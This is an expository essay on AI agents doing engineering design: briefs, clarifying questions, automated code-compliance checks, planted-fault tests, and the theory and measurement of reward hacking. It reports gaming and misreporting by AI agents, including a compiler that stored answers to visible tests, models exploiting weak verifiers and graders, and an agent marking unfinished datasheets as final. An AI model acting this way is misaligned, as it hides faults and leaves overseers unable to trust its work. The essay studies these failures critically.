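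*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in structural engineering software. It presents a system that gives agents analysis programs and "skills", which are files of guidance on particular kinds of structure and analysis. Nine language models were tested on 50 fully specified tasks, three times each. The agents met every requirement in 22.0 percent of attempts with only a generic structural skill, and in 82.9 percent when they could choose specialized skills. With the generic skill, they produced a model of the structure in 87.0 percent of attempts, but matched the reference model in only 25.0 percent. The specialized setup also changed how the system selected procedures and checked the work, so the improvement can't be attributed to the guidance files alone.

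Interviews and guidance files work only if someone can say what the agent needs to know. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied what happens when nobody has explained this. Their agent solved 19.1 percent of tasks from specialized software projects, where a task counted as solved only if the new program passed every test. Giving the agent all the existing software that the correct solution depended on raised the rate by a fifth, to about 23 percent. Having it also summarize what it could learn about that software brought a relative gain of only 4.8 percent.

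In one task, the agent had to set up a tool that searches stored passages for answers to a user's question. Another part of the project put each question into a standard form of words before searching, so the stored passages needed the same wording to match properly, but this was not written in any file. The agent stored the passages without the wording and also missed a second unwritten requirement. Its program ran without errors but failed every test. The agent never looked for either requirement, and nothing in its recorded reasoning suggests that it noticed anything was missing.

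Jiang and colleagues addressed this by having the agent practice. They removed a piece of software from the project, asked the agent to write it again, and ran the old and new versions on the same inputs. The differences exposed conventions that the agent had not learned from reading. The agent recorded each lesson in a note, and the system displayed the note whenever the agent later opened a related part of the project. This raised the success rate from 19.1 to 32.1 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for the best rival method. The rate was 27.5 percent when the agent took notes from the software without practicing, and 28.2 percent when it practiced but had to search for its notes. The benefit varied widely between models. The success rate rose from 16.0 to 42.8 percent with GPT-5.5, but only from 26.0 to 27.5 percent with Qwen3.6-Plus.

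Even with the notes, the agents failed most tasks. The method records only what an agent can put into words, so it can't show how much project knowledge is hard to describe. Still, two engineers rated 75 of the notes an average of 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness. A good deal of what the agents lacked could therefore be stated in a sentence once something had exposed it.

An engineering firm could try the same thing by hiding the beam sizes in an old canopy project and asking an agent to design them again. The comparison would be harder to interpret than in software, where the old version served as the standard. A beam that differs from the old one may be just as good, and the old one may have been a mistake. An engineer would have to decide which differences revealed a convention.

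### When to ask and when to stop

An agent can also ask for what the brief leaves out. Asking is the best way to get missing facts and to resolve conflicts that only the client can settle. It can help with open terms and scope conditions too, if the agent notices them.

Another 50 tasks in StructureClaw-Bench, the test set Qin and colleagues built, deal with this. The requests have missing information, contradictory or unrealistic values, or other problems, and the agent has to clarify, recover or hold off on the analysis. An agent that doesn't run an analysis gets credit only if it also asks the right question or explains what is wrong, because otherwise a program that crashed would look cautious.

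The nine models asked for clarification in 95.8 percent of the attempts that called for it, and withheld the analysis in 97.9 percent of the attempts where it shouldn't have gone ahead. But they met all of a task's requirements in only 82.6 percent of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 asked for clarification and withheld the analysis every time it should have, yet met all the requirements in only 84.7 percent of attempts. In some tasks, the agent must also build a correct structural model from the answer to its question. A language model judged some of the replies, and nobody has calibrated its verdicts against those of professional engineers.

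These results are encouraging for gaps that are visible in the request, such as a missing load or two dimensions that contradict each other. In the PRAXIS case, nothing in the request indicated a gap, and the agent asked nothing. The canopy brief contains both kinds of gap. An agent would almost certainly ask for the span if the engineer had left it out, because the calculation can't start without it, but nothing would force it to ask about a sign.

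Written guidance can make an agent more likely to stop when it should. When Qin and colleagues reviewed their 43 skills, the biggest weakness in 39 of them concerned failures, requests at the edge of what the skill covered, or points where the agent should confirm something. Experts describing a job naturally focus on how to do it and say less about when not to. Most of the revisions specified when to stop, what to ask for and which default values the agent shouldn't rely on. For example, the guidance for China's concrete code now separates the data each check needs from placeholder values that can't be used to show compliance. Three judges preferred every revised version, but this doesn't show that agents produce better designs with the revised guidance.

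Asking too many questions would waste the engineers' time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to seek human input could indicate how well its goals match those of its users, because a badly aligned system has more to lose from correction. But they warn that counting questions could mislead, since a system could ask only where the answer made little difference to it. For example, an agent that asked ten questions about the color of the bolts and none about snow would seem conscientious without being much help. A better rule for the canopy is to ask whenever a different answer would change the size of the beam. The agent can often check this by running the calculation with each possible answer.

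AI companies also give their models general instructions for such cases. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation, but must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the spec also tells models to follow relevant professional norms and to use context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what people want. This guidance resembles the implied terms of a contract.

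The Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. In the clay tile example, an agent that behaved as OpenAI intends would tell the engineer that the tiles are heavier, suggest a number and let the engineer decide, rather than use 15 pounds per square foot without comment or quietly choose another figure.

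The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but it isn't evidence of how they behave on engineering work. The terms "good judgment" and "relevant professional norms" are also open-ended, and a model can't apply them without knowing something about the profession. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Engineers face the same problem when they choose examples for an agent. In the Oregon firm's discussion of drifting snow, for instance, the borderline case would have been the most useful example.

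### The canopy brief rewritten

With these remedies, the engineer could expand the brief as follows:

| Original brief | Rewritten brief | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Use our standard roof weight. | Add up the weight of the layers on the drawing. Our usual 15 pounds per square foot assumes shingles, and this roof has clay tiles. | A scope condition, with its reason |
| Follow the code and its standards. | Also treat the rafters as supporting the beam's top edge only every 24 inches, and calculate the stability factor on that basis. | A cautious reading of an open term |
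| Keep the beam as light and as shallow as possible. | Make the beam no more than 12 inches deep, to line up with the window frames. Within that limit, choose the lightest. | An order of priority |
| (Nothing) | Allow for a 200-pound sign at midspan, because tenants usually add one. | An unwritten convention |
| (Nothing) | Include snow drifting from the main roof, which is 100 feet long and has a parapet. If the method in ASCE 7 doesn't cover the parapet, stop and tell me. | Missing facts and a point at which to stop |
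| (Nothing) | List your assumptions. Ask me about any that would change the size of the beam if it were wrong. | A duty to ask |

The additions differ greatly in importance. The drift doubles the original bending moment of 6,400 foot-pounds, while a 200-pound sign at midspan adds 800 foot-pounds (200 × 16 / 4), or an eighth. An engineer with only a minute to spare should therefore mention the main roof first.

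The new brief still leaves some judgment to people. If the agent stops because of the parapet, someone has to decide how much snow will blow over it. A margin for unforeseen hazards would be a guess, since nobody knows what it has to cover. The instruction "List your assumptions" is open-ended, because any design rests on more assumptions than anyone could write down. The engineer could add the lines about the tiles, the sign and the snow only because she knew about them. If the clinic's wall is too weak to hold the end of the beam and she doesn't know it, the new brief will help only if the agent lists the wall's strength as an assumption.

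## Automated code checks and the faults they miss

A good brief doesn't guarantee a good design, so somebody still has to check what the agent produces. Automated rule checks can do part of this work in seconds, so the agent can run them on every draft and correct the violations they find. This works well for making a design comply with written rules, but the design may still contain faults that no rule covers.

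### The draft-check-repair loop

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*, built such a loop for simple structures. For a 6-meter beam resting on two supports, it would work like this:

1. The agent reads the request and drafts a beam with a certain width, depth and material.
2. An analysis program calculates how far the beam sags under its load and how highly the material is stressed.
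3. A checking program compares the results with the limits. This beam may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, or 24 millimeters.
4. Suppose it sags by 29 millimeters. The program reports the actual value, the limit and the excess of 21 percent, and tells the agent to make the beam deeper or use a better grade of material.
5. The agent revises the beam, and both programs run again. The loop ends when the list of violations is empty. If violations remain after ten rounds, the system warns the user.

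For a given load, sag falls with the cube of a beam's depth, so making this one 7 percent deeper would be enough (1.07³ = 1.23).

Conventional software decides whether these designs pass because language models judge them unreliably. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vibe Building* with a system that designs the structural frames of buildings. When a language model decided which designs to accept, instead of a structural analysis program, 58 percent of the accepted designs broke the rules.

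### Designs and rules that a program can read

A program can check only what the design files contain. A typical 3D building model records where a pipe and a wall are, but not whether the pipe is meant to go through the wall. According to *Engineering as Code* (Song, 2026), checking software therefore reports every such crossing as a clash, and designers learn to ignore the reports, including the valid ones. Checks that rely on names can also miss objects, as when a rule looks for names beginning with "SERVER" and the server is called "DELL-R740-SRV01".

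Song's remedy, Engineering as Code, is to write designs as text files, as programmers do with software. The files record each part and its type, how the parts fit together and where they go. A rule can then add up the power drawn by everything plugged into a power unit, whatever the parts are called. Engineers can also compare two versions of a design line by line. Song's prototype checks a set of telecom racks in under 0.2 seconds.

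Song argues that the lack of such files holds AI back in engineering more than any weakness in the models does. This is still a hypothesis, because Song has not yet run the planned experiments with agents.

Building codes are written in prose, so somebody also has to turn them into software. *CODE-ACCORD* (2024) describes an early method in which experts mark up each passage to show its requirements, scope and exceptions. Another method first picks out the clauses that a computer can interpret, so a clause that depends on an open term such as "readily accessible" may never become a check. Numbers can also be ambiguous. Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCHER* that software can measure even a simple dimension in several plausible ways, depending on how the designer modeled the object.

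### What 98.6 percent compliance measured

Luo and colleagues tried their loop on 44 small design problems involving trusses, frames and three types of beam. They counted a run as compliant if the checker listed no violations at the end. The checker tested sag, stress, the slenderness of compressed truss members and similar limits, which covers only a small part of China's steel and concrete codes.

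Without the loop, 56.8 percent of the designs complied, whether they came from a single prompt, one agent with tools or a team of five agents. With the loop, 98.6 percent complied, or all but about six of 440 runs. The remaining failures were all frames, because the loop could resize a frame's members but not rearrange them. The system marked these designs as failed and left the decision to the user.

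A high score is expected when the same checker guides the repairs and grades the result. But the experiment does show that a language model can use the checker's reports to fix a design. Without the repair step, compliance on a subset of nine problems fell from 100 to 71.1 percent.

The loop also reduced spare strength. A safety factor is the ratio of what a design can withstand to what it has to withstand. The smallest safety factor in each design averaged 10.4 without the loop and 6.7 with it, while material use fell by about 6 percent. Luo and colleagues interpret this as trimming excess, which is reasonable for structures this strong. But a checker can't distinguish excess from a reserve an engineer left on purpose, such as an allowance for a sign on a canopy.

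To guard against the kind of error that sank the Sleipner platform, the team tested their analysis program on ten standard problems. Its results came within 1 percent of textbook solutions or within 2 to 3 percent of a separate program's. However, the test structures were flat and simple, and no registered engineers have compared the finished designs with their own.

In *Vibe Building*, Jiang and colleagues also put finished designs through tests that the agent had never worked against. With the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, their system gave these results on 390 attempts:

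| Test | Share of designs that passed |
|---|---|
| Code checks inside the loop | 91% |
| Movement in recorded earthquakes | 61% |
| Movement in varying wind | 70% |
| Proportions of the beams | 46% |
| All of these | 36% |

With three other models, between 24 and 28 percent of the designs passed every test. The test of proportions comes from a written code clause that requires a beam's clear span to be at least four times its depth, which a program can check from those two dimensions. The researchers left this clause out of the loop's checks to see how often designs would break it, and more than half did. So automated checks can miss a fault that a written rule covers if nobody has included that rule.

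### The ammonia plant

In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) tested a much larger set of checks in October 2026. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 designed a plant near Rotterdam to make 1,500 metric tons of ammonia a day from natural gas. In 63 sessions, at a recorded cost of $255, they produced a process simulation, 14 piping diagrams, datasheets for 52 pieces of equipment, a 3D layout and a study of 72 accident scenarios. Schweidtmann wrote the brief for the main stage, set the budget and made the decisions the agents referred to him.

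The design consisted of linked text files, which the software checked against 466 rules in four layers. The first layer tested the form of entries, such as whether a design temperature was a number with a unit. The second compared files, for example a list of pipes and the diagram that showed them. The third tested physical balances, such as whether as much material left a unit as entered it. The fourth covered selected safety requirements. After each edit, the agent ran the checks, read the file and line reported for each problem, fixed the problems and reran the checks.

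The automated checks reported no errors and 268 warnings in the finished design. They missed a mismatch in the main furnace's heat duty because no rule compared the furnace's datasheet with the flowsheet, which an agent had changed later. The datasheet listed 68,616 kilowatts and the flowsheet listed 69,829.

To find out what else the checks would miss, Schweidtmann planted faults in copies of the files, one at a time. He wrote the first 19 with the rules in mind, such as a pipe that was wider in the list than on the diagram. The checks caught all 19. A separate agent session then wrote 12 more on a copy from which he had removed the checks. He counted a fault as caught only if a report named what was wrong, and the checks caught 4 of the 12:

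| Fault written without sight of the rules | What the checks reported |
|---|---|
| Mistyped tag on a relief valve | The fault |
| One vessel placed on top of another | The fault |
| Risk rating altered by hand in the safety study | The fault |
| Emergency shutdown sharing a sensor with the control system it backs up | The fault |
| Relief valve set above the design pressure of its vessel | Only that something had changed |
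| Plain carbon steel for a drum at −33 °C | Only that something had changed |
| Vessel rated for a minimum temperature above the one it will reach | Only that something had changed |
| Transposed digits in the cost estimate | Only that something had changed |
| Recorded temperature too low for the ammonia to remain a gas | Only that something had changed |
| Product delivered above its boiling point | Nothing |
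| Pressure let-down valve that opens when it fails | Nothing |
| Energy in the exported steam calculated on the wrong basis | Nothing |

The missed relief valve fault could have serious consequences, because the valve would open only after the pressure had risen beyond what the vessel can safely hold. The files included both the valve's opening pressure and the vessel's limit, but no rule compared them. The checks caught four other faults, but they reported one of these, the shared sensor, only as an informational note, which would not have stopped anyone from accepting the design.

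Schweidtmann also planted four implausible values that broke no rule. For example, he lowered a vessel's design pressure from 161 to 100 bar in both places where it appeared, although the vessel operates at about 147 bar, and he divided a pump's operating pressure by ten. As expected, the checks caught none of the four, which he had included as controls. An engineer, though, would probably notice a vessel too weak for its operating pressure.

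These samples are small. The 12 faults are also not a random sample of real mistakes, because an agent made them up, and engineers may make different ones. Even if they were a random sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 65 percent.

### A larger plant with the same pipes

Schweidtmann then asked an agent to raise the plant's capacity by 20 percent, to 1,800 tons a day. Its brief was to carry the change as far as it could on a tight budget, fix what the checks reported and list the equipment that needed resizing. In 49 minutes the agent reran the simulation, updated control settings, datasheets and costs, and edited 128 of the 161 files that another agent had expected the change to affect. The checks then showed no errors.

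But the agent had not resized the plant. The pipes, piping diagrams, vessels and layout were all still those of the smaller plant. By the agent's own calculation, the gas in 36 pipes now moved faster than its design velocity, in 20 of them by more than 10 percent, but no rule compared the flow in a pipe with the pipe's size. If 20 percent more gas flows through the same pipe at the same pressure and temperature, it has to move 20 percent faster, and friction losses rise by about 44 percent (1.2² = 1.44). To restore the old velocity, the pipe's diameter would have to increase by nearly 10 percent.

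In a separate test, Schweidtmann raised the capacity himself and ran the checks once. They returned eight errors, mostly because the flows no longer balanced. An agent can clear errors like these by recalculating the flows, without changing any equipment.

The agent reported most of this itself. It listed the equipment that still needed resizing or a new rating, including the furnace, columns, heat exchangers and relief valves, and said it would not trust its cost figures. The calculated cost of ammonia had fallen from 688 to 674 euros a ton, partly because the vessels and columns kept their old sizes and prices. A manager who looked only at the error count and the cost would have seen a bigger plant with cheaper ammonia and no errors. The software did mark two earlier reviews as out of date, so someone who read further would have had some warning.

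The agent may have stopped early because of the tight budget, although it spent only $8.55 of the $19.90 available. This was a single session, and another might have gone further. The session is good evidence that a design can pass the checks with a major change unfinished, but it doesn't show how often agents leave their work in this state.

No independent engineer has reviewed the plant, so there may be faults that neither the checks nor the agents found. The reviewers were other sessions of the model that designed it. They found problems that the rules could not detect. For instance, the designers had used heat-transfer figures for gases near atmospheric pressure in a part of the plant that runs at 150 bar. A reviewer also noticed that an agent had marked unfinished datasheets as final so that they would count toward a project requirement. But sessions of the same model may miss the same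 faults, and Schweidtmann does not treat their approval as independent.

### Why planted faults can overstate coverage

A check establishes that a design agrees with a rule somebody wrote. How useful a whole set of checks is depends on how many of the faults people and agents actually make fall under some rule:

share of faults caught = share covered by a rule × share of covered faults that the rule catches

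When testers invent faults from the rules, the rules cover every fault in the test. If the rules cover a third of real faults and work perfectly on those, the checks score 100 percent in the test but catch only 33 percent of faults in practice. The 19 out of 19 result on the ammonia plant therefore shows that those rules work on the faults they cover, but not that they cover enough of the faults that occur in practice.

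Song tested a prototype by planting 15 violations in a rack design, including mismatched connectors, overloaded power units and servers assigned to the same slot. The prototype caught all 15 without a false alarm, but every violation belonged to a category that the rules already covered. A better test would use mistakes recorded on past projects, or faults planted by experienced engineers who had never seen the rules.

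Song's proposed system follows the fast rule checks with separate layers for precise geometry, physical simulation and an engineer's approval, and Song does not claim that the rule checks are enough. A quick check of a rack's power budget can leave engineers more time for these later stages, as long as nobody treats a pass as a reason to skip them.

### Turning missed faults into new rules

Every missed fault can become a new rule, and Schweidtmann suggests some himself. A program could compare the furnace duty on the datasheet with the one on the flowsheet. To catch the overloaded pipes, it could divide each pipe's flow by its cross-section and compare the result with a maximum velocity. A single comparison would catch the relief valve with the wrong setting. Most of the eight missed faults could become rules like these, but the let-down valve is harder because whether a valve should open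 or close when it fails depends on what is on either side of it.

Checks for new rules are also becoming cheap to write. Anand and colleagues, who work for a Singapore government agency, had agents write checks for ten building requirements. For each one, experts explained the rule in plain language and marked which parts of two building models complied. The agents revised their program until its results matched the experts' on the first building model, and the researchers scored it on the second. With the best arrangement of agents, the programs correctly classified an average of 85 percent of the relevant parts across four language models. With a DeepSeek model, they reached 95 percent, at about $1.20 per rule. The researchers scored the best version from each run, which may inflate the results somewhat.

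Even at 95 percent, one part in twenty is wrong, which could matter in a large building. The experts had also done the hardest part by deciding what each rule meant. For cases that can't be decided from geometry, such as a staircase with an ambiguous shape, the programs can return "manual check" and leave the decision to a person.

Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can write a rule for it. Writing the rule may take an engineer only an hour, but nobody wrote a check for crowds swaying a footbridge until after the Millennium Bridge had opened. A new rule may also cover only a small part of the problem. The pipe velocity rule would have flagged the 36 overloaded pipes but none of the undersized columns or heat exchangers, which need their own rules. If developers also train models on the results of the checks, the training won't penalize faults that no rule covers.

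More rules also produce more reports for people to read, and the ammonia plant already had 268 warnings. Some reports will be wrong, because a sound rule may not suit an unusual design. Song accepts that no finite set of rules can cover every physical condition, and proposes letting authorized engineers set a rule aside if they record the reason, who approved it and what extra simulation or testing will replace the rule. So far, the prototype can only skip a rule or reduce it to a warning.

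New rules therefore help most with repetitive work. A company that designs similar pump stations every month encounters most of its common mistakes within a few years and can write an automated check for each, but a company designing the first plant for a new chemical process has no such history. As Schweidtmann warns, its existing rules reflect established practice and may flag a good new idea as an error.

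## Rewarding an agent for meeting written rules

The enlarged ammonia plant passed the automated checks although its pipes were too small for the flow. If a developer used those checks as a reward, training would make a model more likely to produce plants like it. An agent can reach the same result without training, by trying many designs and keeping the one that scores best. In both cases a program searches for the best score under the written rules. Engineers write such a problem like this:

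minimize c(x), subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, g₂(x) ≤ 0, …

Here x is the design, c(x) is its cost, and each g measures how far the design exceeds one written limit. If the stress in a beam may not exceed 275 megapascals (MPa), for example, g₁(x) is the stress minus 275, which is zero or negative whenever the beam complies. A competent engineer also respects requirements that nobody has written down. Call these h₁(x) ≤ 0, h₂(x) ≤ 0 and so on. A short argument shows what happens to them:

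1. A sound design meets both sets of requirements, so it also meets the written set. The cheapest design under the written rules therefore costs no more than the cheapest sound design.
2. If it costs less, it can't be sound, because then it would itself be the cheapest sound design.
3. So if the unwritten requirements add anything to the cost of the best design, a complete search under the written rules will break at least one of them.

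Real searches usually don't find the best design, but they still favor any change that saves money by reducing a margin that no rule requires.

### A beam that is strong enough but sags

One example is a steel beam that rests on a support at each end, spans 8 meters and carries 10 kilonewtons (about one metric ton) per meter. The written rules limit its depth to 200 millimeters, the space available in the ceiling, and its stress to 275 MPa. The reward favors the lightest beam.

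1. The bending moment at midspan is wL²/8 = 10 × 8² / 8 = 80 kilonewton-meters.
2. Dividing this by 275 MPa gives the section modulus the beam needs, a measure of how well the shape of its cross-section resists bending. It comes to about 291 cm³.
3. Multiplying the section modulus by half the depth gives the second moment of area, I, which governs stiffness: 291 × 10 = 2,910 cm⁴.
4. The sag at midspan is 5wL⁴/(384EI), where E is the stiffness of steel, 210,000 MPa. This gives about 87 mm, or the span divided by 92.

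A common limit on floor sag is the span divided by 360, which here is 22 mm. The lightest permitted beam would sag almost four times as far. It wouldn't break, but ceilings would crack and doors below it might jam. If the whole load moved with the beam, the floor would also vibrate at about 1.9 cycles per second, close to the rate at which people take steps. Meeting the limit at the same depth requires a beam 3.9 times as stiff, with roughly 3.9 times as much steel in its flanges. The extra steel makes this unwritten requirement expensive to meet, so by the argument above a thorough optimizer will violate it.

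The example uses one load level and no safety factors, and it ignores the beam's own weight and sideways buckling. In practice, a typical safety factor of 1.67 would reduce the everyday stress to 165 MPa and the sag to 52 mm. An engineer might also start from the rule of thumb that a beam should be about a twentieth as deep as its span, and ask the architect for a depth of 400 mm, which would halve the sag to 26 mm. These ordinary habits bring the sag close to the limit before anyone checks it, but an optimizer lacks them unless it learned them in training.

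Whether the sag limit counts as unwritten depends on which documents the agent has. The American steel standard, AISC 360, requires designers to keep deflections from impairing the use of the building, but its mandatory text gives no number. Eurocode 3, the European steel code, leaves the limit to be agreed with the client for each project, though countries may recommend values. The International Building Code limits the deflection of floor beams to the span divided by 360 under the weight of people and furniture, and to the span divided by 240 under the total load. An agent given only the steel standard therefore has no numerical limit to meet. A programmer turning that standard into rule checks could easily skip the deflection clause, because it gives no value to compare a design with.

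### Codes written for designs with slack

When code committees introduced modern load and strength factors, they set them largely to make new structures about as reliable as existing ones. Those existing structures had a good deal of spare strength, because engineers round loads up, choose the next larger stock size and repeat one beam along a whole floor to simplify construction. A committee can therefore set a factor that works well for such buildings without anyone knowing how much of the safety comes from the factor and how much from the spare strength.

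Suppose a floor has 100 beams, and a beam loaded to its permitted limit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during the life of the building. If the designer sizes every beam for the load on the two that carry the most, and the other 98 have enough spare strength to make their risk negligible, the chance that any beam fails is about 2 in 10,000. If an optimizer trims every beam to its own limit, the chance rises to about 1 in 100, assuming the failures are independent, even though every beam complies in both cases. The loss of spare strength in Luo and colleagues' repair loop was a step in this direction.

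An optimizer also tends to exploit errors in the analysis. If a program overestimates the strength of one unusual joint, an engineer who uses ordinary joints may never encounter the error, but a search through thousands of joints will favor that joint because it looks stronger for its weight than it is. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior, describes a case in which researchers trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated a video game. The controller found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from shooting, which worked only because the imitation was wrong.

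### What happens to qualities the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine whose reward depends on only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person wants more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the optimization could not have settled.

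Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with amounts of 1, 1, 7 and 7, no amount can fall below zero, and the reward counts only the first two. The four amounts add up to 16 at first. As the machine shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when the first two are 7.07 and the others are zero. Someone who checked when the total was 20 would have concluded that the reward was working well.

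Under the second theorem, the loss can exceed any given amount, whatever incomplete reward the person chooses, if two conditions hold. First, for any chosen level of value, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Mathematically, the set of possible states with at least that value must be compact. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to ensure this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the first condition fails, some incomplete reward avoids the guaranteed loss.

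The beam behaves much as the first theorem would predict. The lightest design uses the full 200 mm of depth and sags as much as the stress limit allows at that depth. A shallower beam would sag more, but it would also need more steel. The sag is still limited, because a beam of that depth that is strong enough can't be arbitrarily flexible. A written rule can therefore limit how poor a design is in a quality the rule doesn't mention. Access for a fitter has no such protection if no rule is connected to it. The theorems also depend on competition between attributes. If a tidier pipe layout happens to use less pipe, rewarding low cost will make layouts tidier even though nobody asked for it.

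### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A developer might hope to find a simple reward that leaves things out but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine whether such rewards exist. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy and the true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Writing J₁ and J₂ for the average scores under the two rewards, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

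J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A tie under one of the rewards doesn't count as a reversal. For example, a robot might clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom can't be hacked, because no gain under it comes with a loss to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic alone can be hacked, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

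Their first theorem covers any set of policies that can vary continuously in every direction, as when an agent may choose among its actions with any probabilities. In such a set, a proxy that can't be hacked must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward has a direction in which the score rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in policy raises the proxy score and lowers the true score. Considering only policies that already score well under the proxy doesn't prevent this, because that set still has room for such a change.

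The second theorem is more encouraging. For a finite set of policies, there is always some proxy that differs from the true reward, isn't trivial and can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement by requiring that the frequencies with which the policies take their actions not all lie on one line. An agent that has to pick one of ten approved steel connections is in roughly this position. If the true order of three of them is A, B, C, a proxy that puts A first and ties the other two can't mislead the agent. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that a particular set of code checks is one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a similar impossibility result for flawed models of the world, this time without a guarantee for finite sets. A short list of options is therefore less reassuring when the scores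 come from an inaccurate simulator.

Researchers disagree about how much this should worry developers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues themselves describe it as arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that an optimizer is unlikely to reach. They stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. A reversal may also be tiny, such as a preference for a beam that sags a millimeter more. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but only experiments can show how often agents exploit a reward and how much is lost when they do.

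### Visible and held-out tests in software

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in 30 programming tasks, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a written specification and visible tests, which they could run as often as they liked while they worked. Each visible test checked one feature. Zhao and colleagues then ran held-out tests that used several features together. The specification already required these combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets of tests.

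Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, however, and models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps. Individual programs show how differently such gaps can arise:

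| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that an agent submitted | 97% | 0% | It stored answers to the visible tests |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | It was genuine but incomplete |
| Database | 100% | 35% | Its features did not work together |
| Compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | It accepted invalid programs |

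In the first two cases, the search produced a real compiler, then discarded it for a fake one that scored higher. The supervised compiler was developed against a respected suite of over 900 test programs, all of them valid. The suite therefore didn't reward the compiler for rejecting invalid programs, which the language also requires. A set of structural checks that contained only strength limits would similarly fail to test a design's other requirements.

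Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad. Deliberate exploits were rare, and some agents probably found the combinations hard. The developers also didn't train the models on these tests, so the study shows what a search can do with a fixed model. The gap may understate the problem for engineering, because the specification in the study stated everything that the held-out tests required.

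An earlier version of the same work is closer to mechanical design. Agents tried to speed up small parts of graphics-processor software and received a score for each part on its own. In 73.8 percent of the runs, the part became faster but the complete system did not. The gap between success on the part and on the complete system widened from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points as the agents went from 10 to 100 rounds of changes.

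### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers now train many models with verifiable rewards, which means a program checks each answer and awards the points. This method suits code compliance because a rule check can score thousands of designs an hour. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weak checker can accept answers that don't do the task. In the study, models received descriptions of toy trains and had to state a general rule that explained which trains went east, such as "trains with a red car". A model could instead list the eastbound trains by name, and a checker that only compared the answer with the given trains accepted both kinds of answer.

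The researchers trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. The stricter checker renamed the trains and tested the answer again, so an answer that just listed names failed. The model trained with the weak checker began to rely on lists partway through training and did so increasingly, while the one trained with the strict checker rarely did. This is good evidence that the weak checker caused the behavior, though only for one kind of puzzle. Among finished models, Helff and colleagues found 40 such shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort and 84 at its highest.

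Other comparisons suggest the same but are less controlled. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multistep tasks with files and tools, and found that they exploited weaknesses in the grading in 0 to 13.9 percent of runs, depending on the model. A DeepSeek model trained mainly by reinforcement learning had the highest rate. Another model built on the same base but trained mostly on examples had a rate of 0.6 percent. The two also differed in the rest of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

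Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before reward-based reasoning training and one from after. In every pair, the later model exploited its instructions more often, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was far larger in programming tasks than in others. Some of the increase reflects ability, since the earlier models were sometimes too weak to carry out an exploit. None of these studies trained an agent on engineering rule checks. They make it likely that such training would produce designs fitted to the checks, but they don't show how often it would.

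### Machines that used what nobody had ruled out

The closest case to engineering in *AI Finds A Way* is a fusion experiment. Researchers trained a controller to hold plasma in place by adjusting the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists at the reactor had thought impossible for such a controller. But it relied partly on coils that served another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the researchers never to use the method again.

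No engineer at the reactor would have used those coils that way, and nobody had thought to write this convention down. The team easily fixed the omission by removing the controller's access to the coils and retraining it, and the new controller worked. This account comes from an interview with one of the researchers, who gave no measurement of the strain.

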